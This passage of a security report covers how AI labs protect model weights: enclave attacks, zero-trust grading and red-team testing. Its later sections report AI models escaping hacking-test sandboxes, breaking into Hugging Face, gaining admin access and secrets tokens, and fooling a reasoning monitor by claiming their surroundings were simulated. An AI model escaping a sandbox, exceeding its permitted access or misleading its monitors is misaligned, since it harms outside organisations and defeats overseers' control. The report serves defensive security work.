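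The attack also undermined attestation. Chuang and colleagues extracted a signing key from an Intel machine that had passed all of Intel's checks, which let them sign false attestations. They also passed NVIDIA's check by presenting a GPU attestation from a different computer while running the work with no protection.

A thief may therefore not need to enter the lab's data centre. Anyone who owns a suitable server could extract its signing key in private and use it to make an ordinary computer look like an enclave. If the lab's key server accepts any valid attestation, it would send that computer the key that decrypts the weights. The thief would still need the encrypted file, which labs may guard less carefully because it is encrypted.

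Intel (2025) said in October that its technology is still not meant to prevent physical attacks of this kind. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no fix. Intel also told the researchers that it cannot repair existing processors with an update. According to *TEE Anchor* (2026), the remedy is new encryption hardware inside the processor. An older Intel design for personal computers resisted this type of attack because its encryption changed every time the computer wrote to memory. Intel gave up that protection in its server chips so they could encrypt far more memory.

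Two months before these replies, Nertney and Mandakolathur had written that one of NVIDIA's goals was to protect against devices that tap memory connections. NVIDIA relies on Intel and AMD to protect the memory of their processors, so it has not achieved this goal on those processors. Vera Rubin uses NVIDIA's own processors, which Chuang and colleagues did not test. A lab that wants to rent Vera Rubin should ask NVIDIA whether encrypting the same data at the same memory location always produces the same result.

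Until better hardware arrives, protection depends on where the machine is and who has physical access to it. An ordinary attestation contains no evidence of either. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) proposes combining the attestation with a statement, signed by the cloud provider, that the machine is in one of the provider's buildings. Chuang and colleagues mention a stricter option of releasing keys only to individual processors that the user knows are in a safe place. The stricter option suits a lab that worries about its cloud provider, because the first requires trusting that provider.

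### Risks that the design adds

An enclave gives the lab several new things to get wrong. Pattern Labs and Anthropic separate flaws in the products a lab buys from weaknesses that the lab introduces itself. These are some of the second kind, with precautions that a lab could take:

| Weak point | What could go wrong | Precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Rules for releasing the key | Someone who can edit the rules grants himself access. | Require two people outside the cloud team to approve each edit. |
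| Retired software | An attacker runs an old version with a known flaw, and the key server still accepts it. | Remove each version from the approved list when retiring it. |
| Build system | An intruder adds malicious code before the lab records the fingerprint. | Build the program twice, on separate systems, and compare the results. |
| Debug mode | Someone starts the enclave in a mode that lets engineers look inside. | Make the key server refuse enclaves in this mode. |
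| Encrypted file | A thief stores a copy and waits until the key leaks or the encryption breaks. | Guard the encrypted file and cap how fast it can leave. |

Building twice works only if the same source code always produces the same program, which ordinary build tools do not guarantee. The second system should also get its tools separately, since the same corrupted tool on both systems would produce two identical malicious programs.

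### The rented data centre

Suppose the imaginary lab now uses the rented data centre only to answer customers' questions, in enclaves that get their key from the server on the lab's own premises. Whether this keeps out the cloud company's staff depends on their jobs:

| Staff of the cloud company | Can they get the weights? |
|---|---|
| Administrators of the host machines and the hypervisor | No, unless they find a flaw in the enclave. |
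| Storage and network staff | No, but they can copy the encrypted file. |
| Staff who run the company's key service | No, because the lab keeps its key elsewhere. |
| Technicians who can open the machines | Possibly, with equipment like that used for TEE.fail and control of the machine's software |

Technicians with physical access to the machines are the main exception. *AMD SEV-SNP* explains that users of the technology distrust the cloud company as operator of the hypervisor but trust it to look after the physical machine. The same company usually does both, so an attacker who has bribed or infiltrated it may be able to attack through the hypervisor or the physical machine, whichever is easier.

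Without an enclave, the cloud company's own security is the only layer against someone attacking through the company. The enclave can add a second layer against an intruder who takes over the company's systems remotely, but the lab has to keep the two layers separate. Its key server should release the key only to listed processors, so that it rejects a forged attestation from any other machine. The key server's administrators should also build the enclave's program themselves and enter its fingerprint by hand. If the company build system can update both the program and the approved list, an intruder there can put malicious code in the enclave and get the key server to accept it.

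| Path | Independent layers without enclaves | With enclaves |
|---|---|---|
| Remote takeover of the cloud company's systems | 1 | 2 |
| Attack by someone with physical access to the rented machines | 1 | 1 |
| Outside intruder, owned data centre | 2 | 2 |

The last row does not change because an enclave in the lab's own data centre would get its key from the same server as before. The enclave strengthens the encryption layer, since researchers no longer receive the key, but anyone who controls the key server can still get past both the enclave and the encryption.

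The rented data centre falls short of SL3 because of the second row. The remaining layer there is the cloud company's control over who can open the machines, which doesn't stop a dishonest technician who can open them alone. RAND's SL3 rules already contain a remedy, since they forbid sharing machines that store weights with other organisations and require the lab or a high-end security firm, rather than the building's owner, to guard them. At SL4, the lab's hardware must at least be in a separate room that one or two people cannot enter without further approval.

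The lab could therefore rent a locked room for its own machines, hire guards who do not answer to the cloud company, and have one of them watch every repair. A bribed technician would then have to get past both the company's controls and the lab's guards. If the cloud company refuses, the lab should keep its most valuable model in its own data centre and use the rented data centre to serve customers a model whose theft would matter less.

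## Grading zero trust with a maturity model

The imaginary lab now has a gateway in front of its weights, a separate key server, a cap on what its researchers can send out, and enclaves in the rented data centre. SL3 also covers the rest of the company, because an intruder may start with an engineer's email or an office printer and reach the weights from there. RAND requires zero trust there too, at the "Advanced" stage of a scale that CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, wrote for government departments.

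### Five pillars and four stages

In May 2021, a presidential order required US civilian agencies to plan a move to zero trust. CISA issued a draft scale the next month as a "stopgap solution" for agencies writing these plans, according to the Federal Trade Commission's inspector general (FTC OIG, 2023). RAND uses version 2.0 of the scale, CISA's *Zero Trust Maturity Model* (2023). CISA drew on public comments and a review of the agencies' plans for the revision (*Zero Trust Maturity Model Response to Comments*, 2023). In its announcement of the new version, CISA (2023) encouraged private companies to use it too.

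Version 2.0 of CISA's model still appears to be current. *New CISA Guide Helps Agencies Adopt SASE For Zero Trust* (Mascellino, 2026) describes guidance from June 2026, but that guidance concerns network access and does not replace the model. In November 2026, GAO, the US Congress's audit agency, was still telling departments to grade their systems on CISA's model (*Agencies Need to Fully Address Federal Guidance as They Refine Zero Trust*, 2026).

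CISA divides an organisation's security into five pillars:

- identity, which covers both people and programs
- devices, from servers and laptops to printers
- networks
- applications and workloads, meaning programs and services wherever they run
- data, including backups and fragments of old files

Three capabilities apply to all five. Visibility and analytics means collecting and studying records of what happens. Automation and orchestration means letting tools do routine security work and respond to incidents. Governance means setting and enforcing policies.

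An organisation can be at one of four stages in each pillar:

| Stage | What it looks like |
|---|---|
| Traditional | Staff set up accounts and devices by hand. Rules stay fixed, and each pillar works on its own. Staff limit a person's access only when they create the account. |
| Initial | The organisation starts to automate this work and to connect the pillars. It sometimes adjusts access later, and it can see activity on its internal systems in one place. |
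| Advanced | Automated controls work across the pillars wherever possible, so a problem with a laptop can reduce what its owner may do. The organisation manages identities centrally and changes access as risks change. |
| Optimal | Automation is complete. People and programs get only the access they need, at the moment they need it, and monitoring never stops. |

The pillars contain 22 functions in all, and CISA describes each function at each stage. These six show how the requirements grow:

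| Function | Traditional | Initial | Advanced | Optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authentication (identity) | Passwords alone may be enough. | Everyone needs a second proof of identity, and one of the two may be a password. | The organisation begins to use logins that fake pages cannot capture, some without passwords. | Checks continue after login. |
| Resource access (devices) | Nobody checks the device. | Some devices report their own condition. | The organisation verifies the device's condition before first granting access. | Decisions use live information about risk. |
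| Segmentation (networks) | One large perimeter has few barriers inside. | The most critical systems get their own barriers. | Barriers surround more of the systems. | Every application has its own barrier, and connections open only when needed. |
| Development and deployment (applications) | Methods vary from case to case. | Code reaches live systems through a formal, automated process. | Developers lose direct access to live systems. | Administrators lose it too. |
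| Data access (data) | Permissions are fixed. | Automated controls begin to limit access to what each task needs. | Decisions weigh the person, the device and the type of data, and permission expires where possible. | Access is automatic, brief and minimal, with constant review. |
| Encryption (data) | Little data is encrypted. | All data in transit is encrypted, and stored data where feasible. | All stored data is encrypted as far as possible, and keys change regularly. | Data in use is encrypted where appropriate. |

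For a lab, the largest practical difference between Initial and Advanced is probably authentication, because Initial accepts passwords and one-time codes, which a fake login page can capture.

CISA warns that moving to zero trust may take years, and that both the effort and the benefits grow significantly at the higher stages.

### How RAND uses the stages

RAND requires at least the Traditional stage at SL1, Initial at SL2, Advanced at SL3 and Optimal at SL4. It sets no separate stage for SL5 because SL5 includes everything in SL4. The SL1 requirement has no practical effect, since CISA assumes organisations start at Traditional.

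RAND places all four requirements under the security of the network and "other (nonweight) sensitive assets". The stage therefore applies to the company's other systems. Protections for the weights themselves, such as restricted interfaces and limits on the number of copies, form a separate category. A lab that reached Advanced in its email, laptops and code would still not meet SL3 if all forty researchers could download the weights file. Nor would a lab that guarded its weights server well but left its office network at Traditional.

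RAND's rules for weights are generally stricter than the stage it pairs them with:

| Level | Stage | What the stage accepts | What RAND separately requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Traditional | A password alone | A second proof of identity for accounts with sensitive access |
| SL2 | Initial | A password with a second proof | A hardware security key for direct access to the weights |
| SL3 | Advanced | Temporary permission to read data | No direct reading of the weights by anyone |
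| SL4 | Optimal | Blocking transfers that look suspicious | A hardware cap on everything that leaves |

The two scales match more closely on encryption. CISA introduces encryption of data in use at its Optimal stage, and RAND introduces confidential computing at SL4, the level it pairs with Optimal.

The company's general grade still matters for protecting the weights. Several of RAND's experts called security fundamentals, including zero trust architecture, particularly critical at SL2 and beyond. An attacker who controls an engineer's laptop can read internal documents, learn who approves copies of the weights, and wait for one of those people to make a mistake.

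### Grading the imaginary lab

Suppose the imaginary lab spends a year extending zero trust to the whole company and then grades itself. The forgotten copy of the weights is still on the test server. These are the lab's grades:

| Pillar | Function | What the lab does | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Authentication | All staff log in with hardware keys, some without a password. | Advanced |
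| | Identity stores (records of who has an account) | The company sign-on now covers most cloud accounts. | Advanced |
| | Risk assessment | Software scores each login for signs of a stolen account. | Advanced |
| | Access management | An automated system grants access for one task and then removes it. | Optimal |
| Devices | Policy enforcement | Software checks laptops at login and installs updates. | Advanced |
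| | Assets and supply chain | The lab tracks every physical computer but only some virtual ones. | Initial |
| | Resource access | Decisions use verified facts about the device. | Advanced |
| | Threat protection | One central system protects every device. | Optimal |
| Networks | Segmentation | The weights server has its own gateway, but the office network is mostly open inside. | Initial |
| | Traffic management | Rules adapt periodically to automated risk checks. | Advanced |
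| | Traffic encryption | The lab encrypts all traffic and changes its keys on schedule. | Advanced |
| | Resilience | Every service adapts automatically to changes in demand. | Optimal |
| Applications | Access | Automated decisions consider the device and purpose, and permission expires. | Advanced |
| | Threat protection | Every application has defences against some targeted attacks. | Advanced |
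| | Access over public networks | Staff can reach most everyday tools over the internet. | Advanced |
| | Development and deployment | Only automated tools can change live software. | Optimal |
| | Security testing | The lab tests code during development and live software periodically. | Advanced |
| Data | Inventory | An employee keeps a list of important data by hand. | Traditional |
| | Categorisation | Staff label files by hand, using a defined set of labels. | Initial |
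| | Availability | Data moves automatically to where people need it. | Optimal |
| | Access | Permission depends on the person, device and type of data, and expires. | Advanced |
| | Encryption | The lab encrypts everything stored or in transit, but data in use only in the rented data centre. | Advanced |

CISA gives no rule for combining these scores into one grade. An obvious method is to average them, counting Traditional as 1, Initial as 2, Advanced as 3 and Optimal as 4. The lab's 22 scores add up to 66, so its average is 3 and it can claim to be Advanced. If the overall grade is instead that of the weakest function, the same lab is at Traditional.

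| Pillar | Average | Weakest function |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | 3.25 | Advanced |
| Devices | 3.0 | Initial |
| Networks | 3.0 | Initial |
| Applications | 3.2 | Advanced |
| Data | 2.6 | Traditional |
| Whole company | 3.0 | Traditional |

### Why the weakest function should decide

RAND asks a lab at SL3 to adhere to "at least the standards" of the Advanced stage. This most naturally means that the lab has to meet every standard, because "at least" sets a minimum. Averaging across functions would let a lab fall below the minimum in one and make up for it in another.

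The imaginary lab shows why that is a problem. Two of its five Optimal grades are for keeping services running and data available, which does nothing to prevent theft. They raise the average enough to offset the Traditional grade for inventory, but because of that poor inventory, nobody remembers the unencrypted copy of the weights on the test server. Anyone in the building can read that copy because the office network, graded Initial, is open, so a thief could steal the weights from there however well the lab scores elsewhere.

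Averaging also gives every step between stages the same weight. CISA expects the effort and benefits to grow with each stage, so there is no reason to think that one function's move from Advanced to Optimal makes up for another's staying at Traditional.

There are reasonable objections to grading a lab by its weakest function. A lab with one poor grade gets the same result as a lab with 22, which hides progress. CISA also says each pillar can advance at its own pace, at least until the pillars have to work together. And RAND allows a lab to miss an item if it achieves the same end by other means.

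These objections are a good reason to publish all 22 grades, but not to average them. A lab could apply the weakest-function rule and list each exception with a written reason. It might exempt resilience and availability because they do not protect secrecy. It could not exempt inventory unless something else reliably found stray copies of the weights.

The weakest-function rule also gives the lab an order of work. First it should automate its inventory, which would reveal the copy on the test server. That moves the lab from Traditional to Initial, while the average only rises from 3.0 to 3.1. To reach Advanced, the lab then has to track its virtual machines, divide up the office network and automate some of its labelling. After all four improvements the average is only 3.2, so a lab that watched the average would see little reason to make them.

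### Room for interpretation

Two honest assessors could grade the same lab differently, because much of CISA's wording is open to interpretation. Six of the 22 descriptions of the Advanced stage include the word "begins". For authentication, the organisation "begins to authenticate all identity" with methods that resist phishing. A lab that had given hardware keys to a tenth of its staff could argue that it met this description.

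RAND's advice supports a stricter reading. RAND recommends that labs have "mature and effective versions" of one level's controls before they invest in the next level. A lab that has only begun to hand out keys does not have a mature version of that control, even if the lab matches CISA's description.

The grade also depends on which systems are assessed. GAO recommends that several departments record the maturity of their "high-value assets and high-impact systems", so a single department can have many grades. A lab could likewise grade its sign-on system, code repository, office network and weights server separately, which would be more informative than one grade for the company. Quoting the best system's grade as if it applied to all of them would be misleading.

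CISA designed the model mainly for systems under one administration, but also tells agencies to consider the outside partners and service providers they rely on. For the imaginary lab, these include the cloud company. If the cloud company's administrators can reach the lab's servers with weaker logins than the lab's staff use, the lab's authentication grade is a poor measure of the rented data centre's security.

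### Should a lab put its weights on the internet?

The table's "access over public networks" function can look like bad advice for a company protecting secrets. At the Traditional level, some of an organisation's most important applications are available only over private networks. At Advanced, staff can use most of the "applicable" ones over the open internet, and at Optimal they can use all of them. RAND pairs Optimal with SL4, but at SL4 it calls for keeping the weights physically separate from the outside world, and at SL5 for keeping them on a completely isolated network.

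CISA's wording allows a lab to satisfy both Optimal and SL4. Optimal covers only "applicable applications", and only "where appropriate". Connecting the weights server to the internet is not appropriate under SL4, which is meant to isolate it. A note in the model also excludes national security systems from the applications to be opened up, so CISA does not think that everything important should be reachable from anywhere. The exclusion does not cover a private lab's weights, but a similar argument applies to them.

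Organisations that rely on a private network tend to trust whoever is inside it, so the reason for the advice still holds for an isolated system. CISA suggests supporting and securing applications as if they faced the outside world. The imaginary lab can put its email and calendar on the internet, keep the weights server off it, and still build the server's gateway to withstand an attacker who has reached the internal network. A lab should not lose marks for isolating its weights, but it should if isolation is the server's only protection.

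### What the grade leaves out

CISA describes the model as "a general guide" rather than a strict set of requirements. RAND turned it into a benchmark, so a lab that claims to meet SL3 is using it for a purpose CISA did not intend.

The model also omits large parts of security. Among the subjects that CISA names are incident response, forensic analysis, recovery, and the details of logging and alerting. RAND covers some of these separately. SL2, for example, requires a funded team that can respond to an incident at any hour. CISA also leaves out decoy systems, while SL3 includes honeypots, such as a fake copy of the weights that raises an alarm when anyone opens it. (Many experts doubt that honeypots work, according to RAND.)

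The maturity model also omits operational technology, the computers that run physical equipment. Data centres depend on these computers for power and cooling, and RAND wants a lab at SL3 to secure its whole supply chain, including its air conditioners. A lab could be rated Optimal in every function without ever having examined who can log in to its cooling system.

The model's most important limit is that it grades practices, not resistance to attack. Someone can assign all 22 grades by reading policies and checking settings, without trying to break in. High grades mean the company automates its security work and its systems share information. They do not measure how much time or money an attacker would need, which RAND's operational capacities describe.

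Giving higher grades for shared systems can discourage independent layers. At the Advanced stage, CISA expects "centralized visibility and identity control", and an organisation scores higher on the identity stores function if it merges its account systems. The imaginary lab keeps its key server out of the company sign-on so that one forged login cannot open both layers. An assessor who wanted everything merged might mark the lab down for this.

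The wording again allows the safer design. The Advanced stage requires the organisation to begin merging "some" of its identity stores, and the Optimal stage requires integration "as appropriate". The lab can centralise ordinary accounts and document the key server's separation as an exception. It can also send copies of the key server's logs to the central monitoring team, as long as that team cannot change anything there. The lab then gets the central visibility CISA wants without giving the sign-on system control of the keys.

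A lab could reach the Optimal stage in every area and still let one administrator change every access rule. RAND's requirement for two independent layers is meant to prevent this, so a lab needs to report how many independent layers it has alongside its maturity stage.

Grades also go out of date. The lab's inventory might be complete in January but miss a new data centre by June. After a reported breach of Cloud One, the US Air Force's cloud platform, Bernstein (2026) cited experts who called zero trust "a moving target, not an end state" (*US Air Force cloud breach underscores risks ahead of 2027 zero trust*). A lab should therefore date its grades and reassess them after major changes.

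### The Pentagon's checklist and other schemes

The US Defense Department grades zero trust by counting completed activities. Its list has 152, with 91 at the "target" level and 61 more at the "advanced" level, according to FedTech's *Zero-Trust Implementation* (2026). Parts of the department must complete all 91 to reach the target level, and MeriTalk reports a deadline of fiscal year 2027.

The NSA has published instructions for carrying out these activities, which its *Zero Trust Implementation Guideline Primer* (2026) sorts into five phases. Discovery, Phase One and Phase Two lead to the target level, and Phases Three and Four to the advanced level. Help Net Security's *Where NSA zero trust guidance aligns with enterprise reality* (2026) reports 36 activities in Phase One and 41 in Phase Two, which leaves 14 for Discovery. The NSA had not yet published the two advanced phases when ITPro's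 *Is your zero trust model prepared for modern threats?* appeared.

NIST's SP 1800-35, the guide to building zero trust from commercial products, gives worked examples of systems that an organisation can copy, but does not assign grades.

| Scheme | What it provides | Levels | Rule for an overall grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| CISA's model | Descriptions of 22 functions | Traditional, Initial, Advanced, Optimal | None |
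| Defense Department | A list of 152 activities | Target, advanced | Complete every activity for the level |
| NSA guidelines | Instructions for the department's activities | Five phases | Same as the department's |
| NIST SP 1800-35 | Example systems | None | None |

The Defense Department's method avoids the problem of averages, because a missing activity still counts as missing, however well an organisation does the others. A long list of specific tasks is also easier to check than a description with words like "some" and "begins". But a checklist written for the military may contain tasks that a lab does not need. The NSA describes its phases as modular, so a lab could use only the instructions that help it reach CISA's Advanced stage.

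"Advanced" is the top level on the Defense Department's scale but the third of four levels on CISA's. RAND uses CISA's meaning. A claim that a lab has "advanced zero trust" is ambiguous unless the lab says which scale it used.

### What audits have found

US agencies often assess their own progress. For example, one of the four milestones in the Secret Service's zero trust plan was a self-assessment against federal guidance, according to a GAO report. Audits of such plans give some idea of how much to expect from a lab that grades itself.

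In its November 2026 audit, GAO looked at the plans of 22 civilian agencies. Almost all had a plan, but 17 had not fully followed the federal guidance the auditors selected. Officials cited reasons including shortages of staff and money. GAO made 40 recommendations, and 13 of the 17 agencies agreed with theirs.

Several agencies had not fully recorded their stages on CISA's model for their most important systems, including the Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent department. If the department behind the model has trouble completing its own grading, a private lab that claims a single overall stage should be able to show how it reached that stage.

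The Defense Department has had similar difficulties. DoD OIG's *Audit of the DoD's Compliance with the FY 2022 National Defense Authorization* (2025) assessed 11 of the department's 45 components. Seven had plans that contained everything the law required, three had plans that fell short, and one had not submitted a plan. Some officials explained that they first had to identify all their information technology. The department had also not finished its zero trust policies for weapon systems and operational technology. A 2025 GAO report found that four of the department's major IT business programmes had no plan to implement zero trust by the deadline.

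The GAO and Defense Department audits mostly examined plans and records. They do not show how often an agency rates itself at a higher stage than an independent assessor would, and a badly documented system may still be well defended. But the officials who had not yet identified all their technology had the same problem as the imaginary lab with its handwritten inventory. An organisation cannot reliably grade systems it does not know it has, so an assessor should start by searching for servers and copies of the weights missing from the lab's own list.

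## Testing each layer as if the others had failed

A zero trust grade does not show whether an attacker could get in, so RAND also wants labs to hire a red team, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses. An ordinary red team starts outside the company and works inwards, so it may never get far enough to test the second layer. To test each layer separately, as RAND requires, the testers have to start as if the other layer had already failed.

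### Who does the testing

RAND asks for more demanding tests at each level. SL1 needs only a yearly internal review, and SL2 adds a test by an accredited outside firm. At SL3, the lab's own security team attacks its systems continuously, the lab also tests the physical security of its buildings, and an outside red team works under these conditions:

- The team is good enough to imitate an OC3 attacker. Its members will often have worked for groups that specialise in attack, such as Google's Project Zero, and have a record of finding and exploiting flaws.
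- It has substantial funding, so that it can attempt complicated attacks.
- It can read the system's design and source code.
- It has employee credentials, so that it can act as a dishonest member of staff.
- It gets any other access or information it asks for, if this lets it test another part of the system.
- It pays special attention to the interface to the weights and to the system that authenticates users.

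RAND does not say how much funding counts as substantial. An OC3 group can spend up to $1 million, so a test with a $50,000 budget would show little about what such a group could do.

### Two tests for the imaginary lab

In its research data centre, the imaginary lab counts two layers against a dishonest researcher. One is the software through which researchers run experiments, and the other is the hardware device that limits outgoing data to 10 GB a year. The lab could write the tests like this:

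| | Test of the hardware cap | Test of the research software |
|---|---|---|
| Layer that has already failed | Research software | Hardware cap |
| Starting access | Administrator accounts on the weights server, the company sign-on and the company build system | Two researchers' logins and security keys, the software's source code, the accounts of the team that runs the cap, and an uncapped connection |
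| Goal | Send data out of the building faster than the cap allows | Rebuild the weights file from what the software returns |
| Time allowed | Four weeks | Six weeks |
| What counts as failure | More than 770 MB leaves the building, or the testers change the cap's settings. | The testers find any repeatable way to recover weights, even one at a time. |

The 770 MB figure is four weeks' share of the yearly 10 GB. In the first test, the testers control the sign-on and the build system because the research software depends on both, and an attacker might have defeated that software by taking over either one.

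For both tests, the lab can put a terabyte of random numbers on a spare server in place of the real weights, so that a successful attack doesn't expose them. The spare server has to run the same software and sit behind the same cap as the real one for the results to apply to the system the lab uses.

Suppose the testers discover an internet line that the cooling contractor uses for remote maintenance. They reach it from the weights server and send out 40 GB. The research software might still have stopped every dishonest researcher, but the hardware cap has failed its test, so the whole system fails under RAND's rule. The lab can remove the line and repeat the test.

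An outside intruder faces different layers, so the lab needs another pair of tests for the data centre where it separated the key server. In the first, the testers are given the encrypted file and full control of the company sign-on, and try to get the decryption key. In the second, they are given the key and try to get the encrypted file.

### What SL4 adds

At SL4, the outside team must also have a proven record of dealing with capable foreign intelligence services. RAND adds two kinds of test that start next to the weights.

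The first test is automatic. The lab places a program inside the protected area that keeps trying to copy itself and contact a computer on the internet. Some people call this blue-dye testing, after the dye that plumbers use to trace leaks. If the area is supposed to have no connection, one successful contact is a failure. If it has a capped connection, the lab has to measure how much data gets out.

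In the second kind of test, people start at the server that holds the weights and look for unusual ways to get information out, and the lab then closes the routes they find. A lab needs both kinds because an automatic test can run every hour but covers only the routes its programmers thought of, while people are slower but more inventive.

### Isolated systems that were not isolated

Several failures in 2026 involved sandboxes, isolated computing environments where AI companies let their models practise hacking made-up targets. They did not store weights, but they relied on the same kind of isolation that RAND wants around the weights.

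In July 2026, Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs and found three cases in which its models had broken into real organisations. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), an outside partner ran the test environment, and a misconfiguration had left it connected to the internet. The models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, and neither company knew this was false. Anthropic later found a fourth case, from January, so the problem had gone unnoticed for about six months. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not noticed the intrusions.

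Anthropic acknowledges in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had relied largely on a single layer, the configuration of the environment. An automatic check that tried to load a web page from inside the environment would have found the open connection within seconds. The separation between the test systems and the rest of the company held. The tests ran on dedicated infrastructure with no access to Anthropic's sensitive internal systems, so by its account they did not expose the weights.

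The UK AI Security Institute reported a case in August that looks similar but had a different cause. Its testers had deliberately switched on internet access, and one of Anthropic's models then took unauthorised actions. The model did not escape its sandbox, and the institute found no resulting harm, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems*.

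OpenAI's models escaped a sandbox that the company had tested and validated. The sandbox had no direct internet access, but its service for installing software packages could reach the internet. From May onwards, models exploited flaws in that service, some of them zero-days, to get online, and in July they broke into Hugging Face (OpenAI, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, 2026).

A single-layer test could have revealed the weakness without anyone finding a zero-day. Testers who started with control of the package service would have had internet access immediately, because the service was already connected. A simple automatic test from inside the sandbox might have missed this, since direct attempts to reach the internet failed.

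OpenAI also had warnings. It reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June. Staff traced the activity to a hacking test and advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, after the package service had crashed, they found that someone had taken it over, and they rebuilt it. The tests resumed on 7 July, and by the next day the models were online again. OpenAI did not connect its models to the Hugging Face break-in until 20 July.

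OpenAI says the incident did not affect customer data or its products, and it has reported no theft of weights. But the models had also gained administrator access to a research cluster and access tokens for the service that stores its secrets. Outsiders cannot tell how many layers of defence remained between the models and the weights. OpenAI later moved the weights of the main model involved to restricted storage, removed copies from their original research locations and began changing the encryption keys.

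Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that a pre-release OpenAI model left its sandbox and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub, and that OpenAI paused the model. OpenAI disclosed this escape the day before it announced its role in the separate Hugging Face attack.

### Suppliers, accounts and a mistaken upload

Attackers have also got into AI companies through their suppliers. In May 2026, a malicious version of TanStack, a widely used set of free software components, infected two OpenAI employees' devices. The attackers reached some of the company's private code repositories and stole a limited number of credentials, according to OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026). Those repositories also contained the certificates OpenAI uses to prove that its apps are genuine, so the company had to replace the certificates.

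After an earlier supply-chain attack, OpenAI had begun to introduce settings that would have blocked the malicious download, but they had not yet reached these two devices. The limits on the two employees' access held, since the attackers got into only some of the code repositories the two could open. OpenAI found no evidence that anyone had compromised its intellectual property, which would include the weights. Because new settings can reach some laptops before others, a red team should choose the laptops it attacks at random. If the lab chooses, it may hand over ones that already have the new settings.

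OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face by combining login credentials that users had accidentally published with previously unknown flaws in the platform. Palmer (2026), in *OpenAI Claims Its AI Models Went Rogue and Hacked Another Company*, reports that Hugging Face said the intruders had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. OpenAI later said the models had also reached four private code collections. The models tried to change some of Hugging Face's source code as well, but the change never reached its live systems.

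Anthropic leaked some of its code without any attacker being involved. A routine update put the full source code of Claude Code, its programming tool, into a public package, and developers copied about 512,000 lines within hours, according to Built In's *What You Can Learn From Anthropic’s No Good, Very Bad Week*. The package did not contain model weights. At 40 characters a line, the code takes up about 20 MB, so it would barely have counted toward a cap on outgoing data. The imaginary lab's weights file is 50,000 times as large.

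| Incident | What failed | What held | Exposure of weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's hacking tests | Configuration of a partner's sandbox, and checks on it | Separation from Anthropic's internal systems | None, by Anthropic's account |
| UK AI Security Institute's test | The model's respect for its limits | The sandbox | None reported |
| OpenAI's hacking tests | The package service, and the response to early alerts | Protection of customer data and products | No theft reported |
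| OpenAI model's post to GitHub | The sandbox | OpenAI was able to pause the model. | None reported |
| TanStack attack on OpenAI | Security settings missing from two devices | Limits on what the two employees could open | No evidence of any |
| Break-in at Hugging Face | Users' published credentials, and unknown software flaws | Control over changes to live code | None reported |
| Release of Claude Code's source | Checks before publication | Storage of the weights elsewhere | None |

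Companies in these cases repeatedly failed at configuration and follow-up. They assumed a connection was closed, applied a protection to only some machines, or saw an alert and let the work continue. This is a reason for red teams to spend part of their time routinely checking settings as well as searching for new flaws.

The table leaves out any intrusion that nobody noticed, and most of its details come from the companies. The independent evaluator METR and Redwood Research have published their own investigation of the OpenAI case, but it covers the models' behaviour, not the company's security.

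### Decoy copies of the weights

Several of these intrusions went on for weeks before anyone understood them. A decoy, or honeypot, that raises an alert when someone opens it can shorten that time. RAND suggests putting a fake copy of the weights on a poorly secured server that no employee has access to. The imaginary lab could put one on its old test server after deleting the forgotten copy of the real weights.

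RAND does not explain why many experts doubt that honeypots work. One likely reason is that a decoy works only on someone who cannot tell it from the real file. If a server room holds one real copy and three convincing decoys, an intruder who picks at random will open a decoy first three times out of four, but a researcher who uses the real copy every day will never open a decoy. Even an outsider may notice that servers regularly load only one of the files.

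An alert also helps only if someone acts on it, as the June warning at OpenAI shows. Even so, OpenAI plans to add tripwires of this kind.

To test a decoy, a lab has to make an exception to RAND's rule that the red team can see the whole design. RAND wants most employees not to know which decoys exist, and testers who know will avoid them. The lab can leave the decoys out of the documents it gives the testers, then record whether they open one and how long the security team takes to respond. A decoy does not count as one of the two layers, because it cannot stop the weights from being stolen.

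### How much a passed test is worth

If a red team fails to get the weights out, the lab learns that that team did not find a way past one layer in the time it had. How reassuring this is depends partly on where the team looked. Anthropic's first search for break-ins missed the January case because it overlooked a set of test runs that also had internet access. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records and found no other case as serious. A test report should list every exit the testers tried, so the lab can compare the list with the connections its network equipment has recorded.

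Monitoring can miss an attack even when it covers the right records. Anthropic tested a new monitor that reads a model's written reasoning after the event. It would have missed the most serious of the cases because the model repeatedly wrote that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor accepted this. Anthropic's new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour. A monitor that relies on a suspect's explanation is not independent of the suspect, so a lab should test it with attackers who lie.

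Testers also have less time than attackers. Suppose one person working for one week has a 2 per cent chance of finding a way through a layer. An OC3 group of ten people working for three months puts in 130 person-weeks, while a red team of four working for six weeks puts in 24.

| Attackers | Person-weeks | Chance of finding a way through |
|---|---|---|
| OC3 group | 130 | 93% |
| Red team without inside information | 24 | 38% |
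| Red team with the design and code, if this makes each week worth five | Equivalent to 120 | 91% |

Without inside information, the red team would approve this layer 62 per cent of the time, although an OC3 group would almost certainly get through it. The factor of five is an assumption, but the example shows why RAND wants testers to have the design and code even though most criminals start without them. OpenAI's investigation also found that the more reasoning effort its models could put into a task, the more likely they were to probe the sandbox and join in the attack.

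A test result also goes out of date when the system changes. OpenAI warns that gaps can open through human error, or through several harmless-looking changes that combine over days or weeks. The imaginary lab could run its automatic tests every night, and repeat the full tests whenever it adds a data centre, a supplier or an administrator to either layer. Between tests, it could follow RAND's SL3 list by keeping a read-only reference copy of all its security software, known as a gold image, and frequently comparing the running software with it. A mismatch would mean the system in use is no longer the one the red team tested.

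Repairs need testing too. At OpenAI, staff blocked the routes they knew about, and the models found another within days. Later, a different model found key material that earlier models had left in the package service and used it to regain administrator access. A red team should therefore remove everything it has planted or copied, and the lab should check that it has.

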